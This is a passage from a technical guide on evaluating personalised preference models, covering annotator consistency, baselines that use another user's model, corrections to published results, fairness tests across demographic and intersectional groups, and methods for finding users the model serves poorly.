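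Most preference datasets don't repeat prompts on purpose, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then paired prompts whose lists were similar. For PRISM, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction. They called two scores from the same person inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. The median PRISM user gave inconsistent scores on 56.4 per cent of similar pairs.

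One objection is that similar prompts can deserve different scores, especially if the answers differ, and the paper's own figures support this. Its main table lists 683 similar pairs in PRISM, of which 136 (20 per cent) conflict. A robustness check at the same threshold lists 43,933 pairs, of which 55 per cent conflict, and the median of 56.4 per cent appears to come from this larger set. PRISM has 1,396 people, with up to six conversations each and up to six pairs of answers per opening prompt, so the opening prompts alone could supply about 50,000 pairs. Most of the 43,933 pairs are therefore probably different answers to the same prompt, which a person with stable preferences would often score differently.

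The 136 conflicts in the smaller set have a similar problem. The prompts were identical in 135 of them, but the answers were identical in only 65. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the language model that wrote it were the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average, and one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Some people therefore give the same answer very different scores, but these cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the researchers selected them for their conflicting scores.

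A user's scores can also change without reversing their choices, because the user may score everything lower on another day. The noise ceiling for a preference model depends on how often users reverse their choices, so it cannot be calculated from the 56.4 per cent figure.

Ghafouri and colleagues ran a fairer test on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of them to be the same request in different words. On those three, a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of cases and by more than 30 in 17 per cent. For the other four pairs, the researchers decided in advance which prompt was more harmful. Across all seven pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points about 219 times. In 106 of these cases the person had rated the more harmful prompt higher,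 so nearly half of the apparent inconsistencies were reasonable responses to a real difference.

Even the "equivalent" pairs may not be equivalent. Two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average ratings of 80 and 65. This gap suggests that many people responded to the change in wording in the same way, which a model could learn to predict. For a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5 per cent of ratings differed by more than 30 points. People clearly gave some inconsistent answers, but the amount of inconsistency measured depends heavily on which questions the evaluator repeats.

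### What filtering out inconsistent annotators removes

Ghafouri and colleagues give more detail in their appendix on the 18.6 per cent of prompts whose majority verdict on harm flipped after filtering. They repeatedly drew panels of five from the more consistent half of annotators and from the less consistent half, and compared their majority verdicts with those of panels drawn from everyone. The verdict changed for 17 prompts with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half. The dataset probably has 150 prompts, in which case the 18.6 per cent is the sum of the two counts, and filtering out inconsistent annotators alone flips about 11 per cent. Some verdicts would also flip if annotators were split in half at random, particularly on prompts with an average rating near the cut-off of 50.

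A more serious concern is that the filter's measure of inconsistency can penalize annotators for distinguishing between mild and severe prompts. For each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, it divides the variance of an annotator's ratings by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. Suppose five privacy prompts range from mild to severe. An annotator who rates them all 90 has no variance and counts as perfectly consistent, while one who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 counts as much less consistent, even if they would give the same ratings next week.

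The annotators with lower consistency scores rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgments. But permissive annotators may instead distinguish more between mild and severe prompts, and get lower consistency scores as a result. In that case, filtering out low scorers would remove a stable minority view. An evaluator should therefore remove people only for contradicting themselves on repeated items, and check whether the people removed share a point of view.

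Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that consistent answers may not measure what the evaluator intended. For example, someone may consistently reward politeness when the instructions ask about accuracy.

### Scoring a user with someone else's model

Repeated choices can separate Cleo from Ana and Ben, but they cannot separate Ana from Ben. For that, an evaluator can predict the same held-out choices with three models: one fitted to the user's own earlier choices, one fitted to another user, and one fitted to everyone. With unlimited data and ideal models, two of these would give the following accuracies:

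| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise ceiling | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Current model | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Best shared model | 74% | 86% | 68% |
| Own model | 90% | 90% | 70% |

The gap between the last two rows is the cost of sharing from the earlier decomposition. A large gap, like Ana's, shows that the user has stable preferences that a shared model cannot serve.

With real data, a user's own model can do worse than the global model because it was trained on far fewer choices. Comparing it with another user's model helps, since each was trained on one person's data. If the user's own model does better than the other user's model but not the global one, the user probably has individual preferences but has not supplied enough data to make a separate model useful.

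When researchers test a model by swapping in another user's history, they need to choose that user carefully. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, tested a language model that sorted news articles into categories using six earlier articles from the same person. Replacing those six articles with a random person's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, and replacing them with a similar person's lowered it by 3.6. A mixture of other people's articles matched on category and content lowered it by only 0.9 points, so much of the apparent benefit of knowing the user came from knowing the topic.

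The advantage of a user's own history over a similar person's was also smaller for new users, at 0.65 points (interval −1.1 to 2.2), than for users in the training data, at 3.2 points. The task was sorting news, so the differences may not be the same size for preference models, but the same problem arises whenever users write their own prompts. Having all users judge the same pairs largely avoids it. Otherwise, the evaluator should choose a comparison user with similar prompts and a similar amount of data.

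Romanova and colleagues found a related problem with the baseline. Hiding the history from a model trained to use it lowered its score by 4.8 points, but a model trained without history scored only 2.3 points below the full model. Evaluators should therefore train a separate global model as well as test the personalised model with its personal part switched off.

### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues applied the three-way comparison to preference data with a method called Reward Basis Decomposition. It gives user u the score

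$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

Here e(x, y) is a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing preference model uses to represent the prompt and answer. The matrix V contains a small set of scoring directions that all users share. The weights w̄ describe the population's preferences, and δ_u describes how user u's preferences differ from them. Training penalises large differences, so the model departs from w̄ only where a user's data support it.

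The first test used 60 simulated users with planted preferences, who all judged the same answers. For 37 per cent of the distinct pairs, at least two users chose opposite answers. A user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero. Topic differences cannot explain that result, because they would tend to make a user's own direction look better.

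The penalty partly explains why the difference was so close to zero. At the chosen setting, each user's direction was almost the same as the population's, so swapping one user's direction for another's could hardly change the predictions. But the researchers chose the penalty for its performance on separate validation data, and individual terms did not help on Community Alignment even without a penalty.

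Researchers tested whether PRISM had enough data per user by adding artificial preferences to it. They divided users into two groups, removed any existing preference along one direction in the model's representation, and gave the groups opposite preferences along that direction. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83. After the preferences were added, a user's own direction scored 0.88 and the global direction scored 0.57.

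This was an easy test, however. The weakest planted signal was half as large as the typical difference between two answers, and all of it lay along one direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the component of a difference along a random direction is typically 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of the difference's length. The planted signal was therefore about 32 times as large as that component in an ordinary pair. Two large groups with exactly opposite tastes are also easier to find than a thousand people with slightly different ones. Testing weaker signals would show how small a preference the method could detect, which would make the null result on real data much more informative.

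### The correction to LoRe

Reward Basis Decomposition builds on *LoRe*, an earlier method with much better reported results. *LoRe* gives each user a weighted mixture of a few shared scoring functions. For a new user, it learns only the weights, so a few of their choices should be enough. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reported that their method predicted unseen users' preferences better than earlier methods did.

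LoRe's public code contained the formatting error described in the first section, which marked rejected answers with brackets. Eldagla and colleagues report that the error affected the published accuracies, citing private correspondence with LoRe's authors. They also found that the code took its reference direction from an internal layer of the existing preference model instead of its scoring layer. With the formatting corrected, LoRe no longer outperformed the existing preference model, and both were about 59 per cent accurate.

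Both checks in this section could have revealed the problem. An accuracy of 98 per cent is possible only if people repeat at least 96 per cent of their choices, which is implausible for conversations about values and controversial subjects. A model that recognises brackets works equally well for every user, so a user's own model, another user's model and the global model would all have scored about 98 per cent. High accuracy on unseen users did not rule out the problem, because their data contained the same brackets.

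The correction leaves the published figures unsupported but does not show that the method can never work. On the simulated users, LoRe scored 51 per cent with one shared function and 89 per cent with two. Its weights cannot be negative, so with one function it cannot represent two people with opposite tastes. Reward Basis Decomposition allows negative weights and scored 89 per cent with one function. An evaluator who had tried LoRe with only one function would have missed the users' individual preferences.

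### Reported gains on PRISM

Other studies report that personalisation helps on PRISM, but none used Reward Basis Decomposition. The results below are from PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark that Ryan and colleagues filtered for contested prompts.

| | Without personal information | With personal information |
|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe, prompted language model (70B) | 54.4% | 57.8% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned preference model (70B) | 63.5% | 64.0% |
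| P-GenRM (8B), against a fine-tuned shared model | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM (8B), combining 24 scores for each answer | 63.3% | 68.1% |

Ryan and colleagues improved a prompted language model by showing it examples of the user's earlier choices. A shared model trained on other people's comparisons did better. Adding written descriptions of each user raised the shared model's accuracy by half a point, well within the margin of error. With the two smaller models they tested, the descriptions slightly lowered accuracy.

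The descriptions contained some information about the users. PRISM participants had said at the start what they wanted from a language model, and an AI judge compared these statements with the descriptions. For the largest model, the judge found a strong match for 56.1 per cent of users, compared with 46 to 47 per cent when the researchers paired descriptions with random users. A method can therefore learn something true about a person without predicting their choices much better.

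*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of a gain. Its language model is trained to read a user's earlier choices, infer what the person cares about, write scoring criteria and then apply them. Its 2-point advantage over the shared model is more than twice the standard error of the difference. But unlike the shared model, P-GenRM also reasons in text before it scores an answer, and its training had two additional stages, so access to the user's history may not explain the whole gain. The version with 24 scores averages 16 based on the user's own preferences and 8 based on those of similar users, and such averaging can also reduce errors in a model that isn't personalized.

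A more direct comparison uses the same trained model and the same number of scores. Accuracy was 65.8 per cent with eight scores based on the user's own preferences and 57.7 per cent with eight based on similar users' preferences. The 8-point difference shows that the model's accuracy depends on whose history it is given, though topic may account for part of the difference, as it did with the news articles. Accuracy with similar users' preferences was also lower than the shared model's 63.3 per cent, which suggests that the wrong history can make P-GenRM less accurate. Training the same model without any history would show how much the right history helps.

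These gains are compatible with the null result from Reward Basis Decomposition. Filtering for contested prompts lets personal preferences make more of a difference, and P-GenRM uses the text of earlier conversations instead of adding up fixed features of an answer. Neither study measured how consistently users choose, so it is unclear how close 68 per cent is to the highest accuracy possible.

### Reading a null result

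The null result is good evidence that PRISM and Community Alignment do not contain large individual differences of the simple kind that Eldagla and colleagues planted. It also gives developers a practical reason not to use this form of personalisation on similar data. But it does not show that everyone wants the same answers, because the method could miss preferences that depend on the topic, as well as the weak or unrepresented preferences mentioned in the first section.

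A person may want long answers about history and short ones about cooking. A model with one fixed direction per user would average the two and might represent that person as having no preference about length. The average gain across users can also be close to zero when a few people benefit a lot. If 5 per cent of users gained 10 points each and everyone else lost half a point, the average would rise by only about 0.03 points. An evaluator should therefore estimate the spread of individual gains, using the split halves described in the previous section.

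Having users judge the same pairs more than once would narrow down the explanations. If users contradict themselves so often that the shared model already predicts their choices nearly as well as possible, no other method will do much better. If they repeat their choices reliably but disagree with each other on the same pairs, they have real differences in preference that this class of model has failed to capture.

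### Choosing what to do next

The evidence for most users will be too noisy to place them individually in this table with confidence. It is safer to apply the table to groups of users with similar errors, and to individuals only after collecting more comparisons and repeated comparisons from them.

| Accuracy compared with the noise ceiling | Other evidence | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
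| Close to a low ceiling | Users often reverse their own choices | Indifference, unclear instructions or carelessness | Clarify the task, allow ties and use answers that differ more |
| Well below | Own model beats both the other user's and the global one | Stable preferences that the shared model misses | Personalise, then test on new topics |
| Well below | Own model beats the other user's but not the global one | Individual preferences, but too little data | Collect more comparisons and combine the own and global models |
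| Well below | All three perform alike, and users mostly agree with the majority | Faults in the shared model | Improve the shared model |
| Well below | All three perform alike, but users reliably disagree with the majority | Preferences that this class of model cannot capture | Try another representation or type of model |
| Above | Accuracy is high even with another user's model | A leak in the data, or a ceiling set too low | Check the formatting, the data split and the repeat test |
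| Unknown | No repeated pairs | Inconsistency and missed preferences are both possible | Collect repeats before removing or personalising for anyone |

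## Testing groups named in advance

Evaluators often know a user's age, country, gender, first language or politics, and can test whether a preference model serves some groups worse than others. They should name the groups before looking at the errors, because any large dataset contains some group with a high error by chance.

There is good reason to expect a preference model's error to differ between groups. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two unnamed AI models side by side and choose between them. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Many of the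 lower-ranked models were too close to rank reliably, so some of these differences are due to chance. The study measured which AI models people like, not how well a preference model predicts their choices, but a preference model trained mostly on younger people's choices could easily have a higher error for older users.

### Choosing the groups and the smallest gap that matters

The evaluator should write down the groups, the comparisons to include, the loss, and the smallest gap that would justify action, such as 5 percentage points.

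Broad categories can hide opposite effects. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reports that South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women were less likely. If both groups were combined into a single category for Asian women, these differences would partly cancel out.

Some people are also recorded in the wrong group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) used a dataset in which some annotators gave conflicting answers about themselves, such as two different age groups. Such mistakes usually make the gap between groups look smaller. If two groups are the same size and 10 per cent of each are recorded in the other, a true gap of 7 points will appear as 5.6.

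The size of the overall gap also depends on which comparisons the test includes. According to *Beyond Demographics* (2025), annotators' attributes seem to affect their judgments most when the content concerns their own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic text. If such content makes up a tenth of the test, a 20-point gap on it adds 2 points to the overall gap. An evaluator who expects this should name those topics in advance and report the results on them separately.

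Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, define a fair preference model as one whose performance differs between any two groups by no more than a tolerance τ:

$$\max_{i,j}\,|q_i - q_j| \le \tau$$

Here q_i is the model's performance for group i, and the usefulness of the definition depends on the choice of q. One of their versions uses the average probability that the model gives to the answers people chose, which is close to accuracy. Another, which they call equalized odds, checks for differences between groups separately among the comparisons the model got right and among those it got wrong. As printed, a model could satisfy it exactly with 90 per cent accuracy for one group and 60 per cent for another, if its confidence when right was the same for both groups, and so was its confidence when wrong. For the purpose here, q_i should be the user-averaged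 error within the group.

### A worked example with two unequal groups

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 400 native speakers of English and 80 people who learned English later.

| | Native speakers | Later learners |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 | 80 |
| Test comparisons from each | 20 | 20 |
| User-averaged error | 31% | 38% |
| Standard deviation of measured errors | 13.0 points | 13.4 points |
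| Standard error of the average | 0.65 points | 1.5 points |

The gap is 7 points. Its standard error is √(0.65² + 1.5²), or about 1.6 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 3.8 to 10.2. The evaluator can also get the interval by resampling whole users, as before, drawing separately from the 400 native speakers and the 80 later learners to keep the group sizes fixed.

The interval excludes zero, so the model almost certainly does worse for later learners. But the interval includes values above and below 5 points, so the evaluator cannot yet tell whether the gap is large enough to matter. If the whole interval were above 5, the evaluator could conclude that the gap matters, and if it were between −5 and 5, the evaluator could rule out a gap of 5 points or more.

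The later learners, the smaller group, account for 84 per cent of the variance in the estimated gap. Doubling the number of native speakers would narrow the interval only from 6.4 points to 6.1, while doubling the number of later learners would narrow it to 4.9. If the gap stayed at 7 points, the evaluator would need about 290 later learners to show that it exceeds 5. Choi and colleagues' guarantee for a trained model also depends on the size of the smallest group, because it includes an error term that shrinks with the square root of that size.

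### Correcting for the number of tests

If a model serves every group equally well, a test at the 5 per cent level still has a 5 per cent chance of finding a gap. With 12 independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. Three corrections are common:

- Bonferroni's method divides 5 per cent by the number of tests, k, and compares every p-value with the result.
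- Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/k, 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni's method and never finds fewer gaps.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × j/k, and accepts that finding and all those with smaller p-values. It limits the expected share of false findings among all findings, which is a weaker promise.

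The table applies them to five attributes.

| Attribute | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | <0.001 | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Age | 0.012 | – | Gap | Gap |
| Country | 0.020 | – | – | Gap |
| Politics | 0.035 | – | – | Gap |
| Gender | 0.400 | – | – | – |

Holm's method suits an audit in which each finding could lead to a public claim. Benjamini–Hochberg is more useful for deciding which groups to study further. The intervals also need correcting. With five gaps, one simple correction is a 99 per cent interval for each, which for first language would run from 2.8 to 11.2 points.

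Testing every pair of groups takes many more tests as the number of groups grows. Eight groups form 28 pairs, but comparing each of the others with one reference group takes only seven tests. Choi and colleagues use this shortcut in training, though they point out that two groups each within 3 points of the reference can still differ from each other by 6.

### Small intersections

Combining attributes soon produces groups with very few people. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from hospital data. Of 5,000 patients, 2,689 were women and 620 were women over 80, but only six were Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into "other".

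Herlihy and colleagues instead fit one regression to all the groups:

$$\min_{\theta_0,\theta}\;\sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\big(\theta_0 + \theta\cdot\phi^a - Z_a\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

Z_a is the measured performance for group a, and σ_a² is its sampling variance, so larger groups get more weight. The list φ^a describes the group's attributes, with one entry for each age band, sex and ethnicity and one for each full combination. The penalty λ pulls the coefficients towards zero. With no penalty, the regression returns each group's own average, and with a very large penalty it gives every group the same value. Cross-validation is used to set λ between these extremes. On the hospital data, the estimates for small groups were much more accurate than separate averages. The intervals were up to 20 per cent narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

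The method needs only a performance figure for each group, so an evaluator could apply it to errors averaged per user, basing σ_a² on the number of users rather than the number of comparisons.

A multilevel model similarly shrinks each intersection towards the value that its separate attributes predict. Suppose the error is 30 per cent for younger native speakers, 4 points higher for older people and 7 points higher for later learners. If the effects simply add up, older later learners should have an error of 41 per cent. The evaluator has 12 such people, with 20 comparisons each, and measures an error of 48 per cent, with a standard error of 3.9 points. If intersections typically differ from the sum by 3 points, the weight on the measured 7-point excess is 3²/(3² + 3.9²), or 0.37, and the estimate is 41 + 0.37 × 7, or about 44 per cent. The interval, ignoring uncertainty in the 41, is roughly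 39 to 48, so the data from these 12 people are not enough to tell whether the intersection has a higher error than its separate attributes predict.

To test this across all intersections together, Herlihy and colleagues compare a regression that has only the separate attributes with one that adds their combinations. A model without combinations cannot detect effects specific to an intersection. Petrova and colleagues' model adds separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so it would miss a preference found only among, say, young conservatives. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, ethnicity had an effect only in combination with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the harm, but adding these combinations hardly improved predictions overall.

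The same regression can test whether differences in prompts explain a gap between groups. Kirk and colleagues found that older PRISM participants asked more about elections and travel, and that women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues. An evaluator can fit the errors to topics and then add the groups. If adding the groups doesn't improve the fit, better data on those topics may close the gap. Herlihy and colleagues stress that such an explanation does not make the harm smaller. They also warn against treating a null result as proof of equality. Their tests found no variation between groups in the share of high-risk patients the system missed, but they call this result inconclusive because the intervals were so wide.

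### Three quantities that studies call bias

Studies of group bias in preference models measure at least three things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

| Quantity | What the evaluator compares | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal accuracy | How often the model predicts each group's choices | Choices by members of each group |
| Unequal average score | The scores of texts associated with each group | Texts only |
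| Closeness of opinions | The model's ranking of survey answers with each group's answers | Survey responses by group |

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) measured both accuracy and average score. They used fixed rules to rewrite 1,843 prompts, along with a preferred and a rejected answer to each, from mainstream American English into African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Across 17 preference models, accuracy was 4 points lower on average for the rewritten texts, and the drop remained statistically significant after Holm's correction for 12 of them. But the groups compared were dialects rather than users. The "correct" answer was the one labelled in the original dataset, and no speaker of African American Language chose between the rewritten answers.

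All 17 models also gave the rewritten answers lower scores on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The size of this difference was a poor guide to how much accuracy a model lost. The model with the largest difference lost 2 points of accuracy, which could be chance, while one with about half that difference lost 7. This can happen because a penalty that lowers both answers' scores equally leaves their order unchanged.

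The score result also depended on whether people or machines wrote the texts. Mire and colleagues tested 2,365 human-written texts in African American Language and human translations of them into mainstream English. Six of the 17 models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, and nine scored them significantly lower. Some of the penalty in the main test may therefore be due to awkward machine-made text. However, the human-written texts had no prompts, which is unusual for these models.

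Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, compared only average scores. They treated eight academic fields as occupational groups and collected the titles and abstracts of 2,000 papers from each. Eight preference models scored each abstract as a response to a request for an abstract with that title. They assumed that abstracts from every field are equally good, so a fair model should give all fields the same average score, but none of the models did. The F-statistic, which compares variation between fields with variation within them, ranged from 70 to 518, where 1 would mean no difference. For each model, 23 to 26 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly.

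With 16,000 texts, even small differences are statistically significant. The F-statistics imply that field accounted for 3 per cent of the variance in scores for the most even model and 18 per cent for the least even. A more serious problem is that a preference model's scores are not comparable between prompts. Its predictions depend only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so a developer could remove or double the gap between physics and economics without changing any predicted choice. Average scores do matter if a developer compares answers to different prompts, for example by keeping only training examples that score above a cut-off.

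Song and colleagues also conclude that the best preference models are the fairest, because the two highest-ranked ones had the smallest gaps between fields relative to their average score. But that ratio depends on where each model's scale starts, which is arbitrary. If field averages run from 4 to 5 around a mean of 4.5, the relative gap is 22 per cent, and adding 10 to every score reduces it to 7 per cent. By F-statistic, the top-ranked model had the second most uneven scores across fields among the eight models.

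Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, studied opinions. Seven preference models scored each possible answer to 493 questions from US opinion surveys, and a formula turned the scores into percentages that add up to 100. For a set of questions Q, closeness to a group is

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{D(\text{model}_q,\text{group}_q)}{D_{\max}}\right)$$

where D measures how far the model's percentages are from the group's and D_max is the largest distance possible. A value of 1 means a perfect match. In a parallel test on PRISM, closeness to all participants together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, depending on the model. On the survey questions, the models largely agreed about which groups they were closest to, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Describing a group in the prompt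 barely moved the models towards it.

Absolute values of this measure are hard to interpret because they depend on how widely a model spreads its scores. Suppose 60 per cent of a group agree with a statement. A model that scores "agree" 0.4 higher than "disagree" puts 60 per cent on "agree", which matches the group. If all its scores were ten times as large, it would rank the answers in the same order but put 98 per cent on "agree", and closeness would fall to 0.62. A model that scored both answers equally would get 0.90. Differences in spread may explain part of the range from 0.732 to 0.930. The ordering of groups within one model is better evidence, and Elle puts more weight on it.

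A model can match a group's opinions perfectly and still predict its members' choices poorly. In this example, the matching model would be wrong about 40 per cent of the group. Only comparing accuracy shows whether a preference model predicts one group's choices worse than another's, and that comparison requires choices from members of both groups.

### Six demographic features in PRISM

Raj tested whether demographic features explain how PRISM participants use the rating scale. He compared each person's slope and offset from PEBS with their age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after Bonferroni correction, and gender explained about 1.8 per cent of the variance in offsets.

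If the sample were half men and half women, that would correspond to a gap of roughly 3 points on the 100-point scale, and individuals' offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Knowing someone's gender would reduce the typical error in guessing their offset by less than 1 per cent. Raj concludes that demographic groups cannot replace estimates for each person, and the evidence supports this for rating habits. With 1,394 people and 12 tests, the analysis would probably have detected any difference between two groups of equal size that explained more than about 1 per cent of the variance.

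The analysis does not show whether the preference model is equally accurate for men and women, or for any other groups, because offsets have no effect on accuracy. To test accuracy, Raj would have to repeat the analysis using each person's rate of wrong predictions instead of their offset.

### What equal averages can hide

Suppose a model's error rate is 30 per cent for every older user, 10 per cent for half of the younger users and 50 per cent for the other half. Both age groups average 30 per cent, so comparing the averages shows no gap, even though the model does no better than chance for half of the younger users.

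Even when the gap between two groups is real, users can vary widely within each group. In the worked example with native speakers and later learners, suppose users' true errors are normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The 7-point gap then explains only about 10 per cent of the real variance between users. If one user were picked at random from each group, the later learner would be better served 27 per cent of the time. About 15 of the 80 later learners and 16 of the 400 native speakers would have an error above 45 per cent, so a remedy aimed only at later learners would miss about half of the worst-served people. Evaluators should therefore report the spread within each group as well as its average, and also look for groups defined by what people prefer.

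### Why named groups still matter

There is a legal argument for continuing to measure demographic groups, although some people conclude that evaluators should measure individuals instead. Choi and colleagues note that society gives special protection to groups defined by traits such as age, race and sex. A developer may be held responsible for a gap between such groups even if it explains little of the total variance.

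Named groups also make it easier to hold developers to account. An outside auditor can recruit 300 later learners of English and check a published figure. A claim about a cluster that exists only in a developer's statistical model is much harder to check, and the cluster's members may not know they have anything in common.

Some harms also fall on a group as a whole. Mire and colleagues distinguish worse service from representational harm, which here means treating a dialect as inferior. They found that preference models favoured mainstream English replies even when the prompt was in African American Language. A speaker of African American Language could object to this bias even if the model predicted their own choices well.

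Overall averages can hide such harms. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people choose one AI model for everyone in the US. Panels of 100 white people appeared to choose models that suited the population as a whole better than representative panels of the same size did, but those models served non-white people worse.

Finally, evaluators need far less data per person to measure a group than to measure an individual. With 20 comparisons from each user, the standard error is 1.5 points for the average error of the 80 later learners, but 11 points for the error of any one of them. That is enough data for a developer to identify the disadvantage to later learners with confidence, but not to tell which of them the model serves badly.

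## Finding poorly served users without group labels

Some badly served users share no label that an evaluator would think to test. Among the younger users in the earlier example, half had an error of 10 per cent and the other half had an error of 50 per cent, and comparing age groups could not separate them. An evaluator can look for such users by examining their choices, the model's mistakes and the features of their prompts.

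| Method | What it can find | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank users by shrunken error | People for whom the model is often wrong | About 20 or more test comparisons from each user |
| Flag low agreement with the majority | People whose choices usually differ from other people's | Pairs that several users judged |
| Relate error to support rate | Worse service for rarer preferences | Shared pairs, test comparisons and some repeated pairs |
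| Cluster users | Sets of people with similar choices, or for whom the model makes similar mistakes | Dozens of comparisons from each user, ideally on shared pairs |
| Search features | Kinds of prompt or user with a high error | Recorded features and many users |
| Reweight towards the worst case | The highest average error for any group of a given size | Every user's error |

These methods look for extremes, so they produce candidates even when a model serves everyone equally well. The evaluator has to judge the candidates using only comparisons set aside before the search or collected after it.

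### Ranking users by shrunken error

Shrinkage changes which users rank as worst served. In the population used earlier, with an average accuracy of 65 per cent and a true standard deviation of 8 points, a user with 3 correct predictions out of 10 has a lower raw accuracy than a user with 54 out of 120. But their shrunken estimates are 57 and 50 per cent respectively, so the user with more data ranks as worse served. Users with few comparisons rarely rank among the worst served after shrinkage, so an evaluator who wants to find the poorly served users among them has to collect more comparisons from everyone whose raw accuracy is low.

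A high error can also come from hard prompts or inconsistent answers. If other users judged the same pairs, the evaluator can subtract their average error on those pairs from the user's own. A difference near zero means the pairs were hard for everyone. To confirm that a user is poorly served, the evaluator needs new comparisons on prompts that other users also judge, with some repeated to measure consistency.

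### Agreement with the majority

Dong and colleagues flag any user who agrees with the majority vote less than half the time. Among their eight simulated PersonalLLM users, this rule flags user 8, who agrees with the majority on 33 per cent of pairs. The table gives the accuracy of five kinds of model.

| Model | User 8 | Lowest of the other seven | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model trained on merged choices | 35% | 58% | 72% |
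| User identifier added to the prompt | 36% | 69% | 73% |
| Separate model for each user | 71% | 73% | 81% |
| Learned profile for each user | 57% | 83% | 84% |
| GPO, which infers preferences from earlier choices | 81% | 46% | 72% |

The shared model failed user 8 because it had learned the majority's preferences well. If it picks the majority's answer on a share q of pairs, its accuracy for this user is 0.33q + 0.67(1 − q), and setting that to the observed 0.35 gives q = 0.94. Reversing every prediction would have given 65 per cent accuracy for this user, almost as high as the separate model's.

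The model with the best average served user 8 much worse than a separate model did. GPO served user 8 best, but it did worse than chance for two other users. The separate models were less accurate than the shared model for two users, by 2 and 5 points. They also needed a lot of data. Their average accuracy rose from 74 per cent with 1,000 training samples to 86 per cent with 100,000, and few real users would supply even 1,000.

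The flag misses poorly served users when there is no stable majority for them to disagree with. In P-SOUPS, every user agrees with the majority 51 to 59 per cent of the time, so nobody counts as a minority user, yet the shared model's average accuracy is about 50 per cent.

It can also flag people wrongly. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 348 people who labelled English tweets as sexist or not, in separate panels of six. Each person judged about 57 tweets. Agreement with the panel's majority averaged 84.7 per cent and ranged from 43.5 to 100 per cent. For the person who agreed least, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 31 to 56 per cent, so that person may hold opposing views or may have labelled almost at random.

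Whether a user is flagged also depends on who else is on the panel. If 10 per cent of annotators held a minority view, about three of the 348 would hold the common view but be on a panel where most of the other five held the minority view. To confirm a flag, the evaluator should collect the user's choices on new pairs that a larger and different set of people has judged. With about 50 such pairs, the evaluator has an 80 per cent chance of showing that someone like user 8 agrees with the majority less than half the time.

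### Relating error to support rate

Support rate measures how common a user's preferences are. For simulated users, who can judge any pair, Zhao and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{Supp}(u) = \frac{1}{n_u(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n_u}\sum_{v\neq u}\mathbf{1}\big[v \text{ makes the same choice as } u \text{ on pair } i\big]$$

With real people, the inner average must be taken over the other users who judged that pair. Support rate varies more gradually than majority agreement. If 49 per cent of other users share someone's choice on every pair, that person's support rate is 0.49 but their agreement with the majority is zero.

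Zhao and colleagues then fit a straight line to users' accuracy against their support rate. A steep slope is supposed to show that the model predicts rare preferences poorly, but users who choose carelessly can produce the same slope. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, other users make the common choice 90 per cent of the time, and the model predicts that choice on 80 per cent of pairs. A user who makes the common choice with probability c has a support rate of 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) and an accuracy of 0.8c + 0.2(1 − c).

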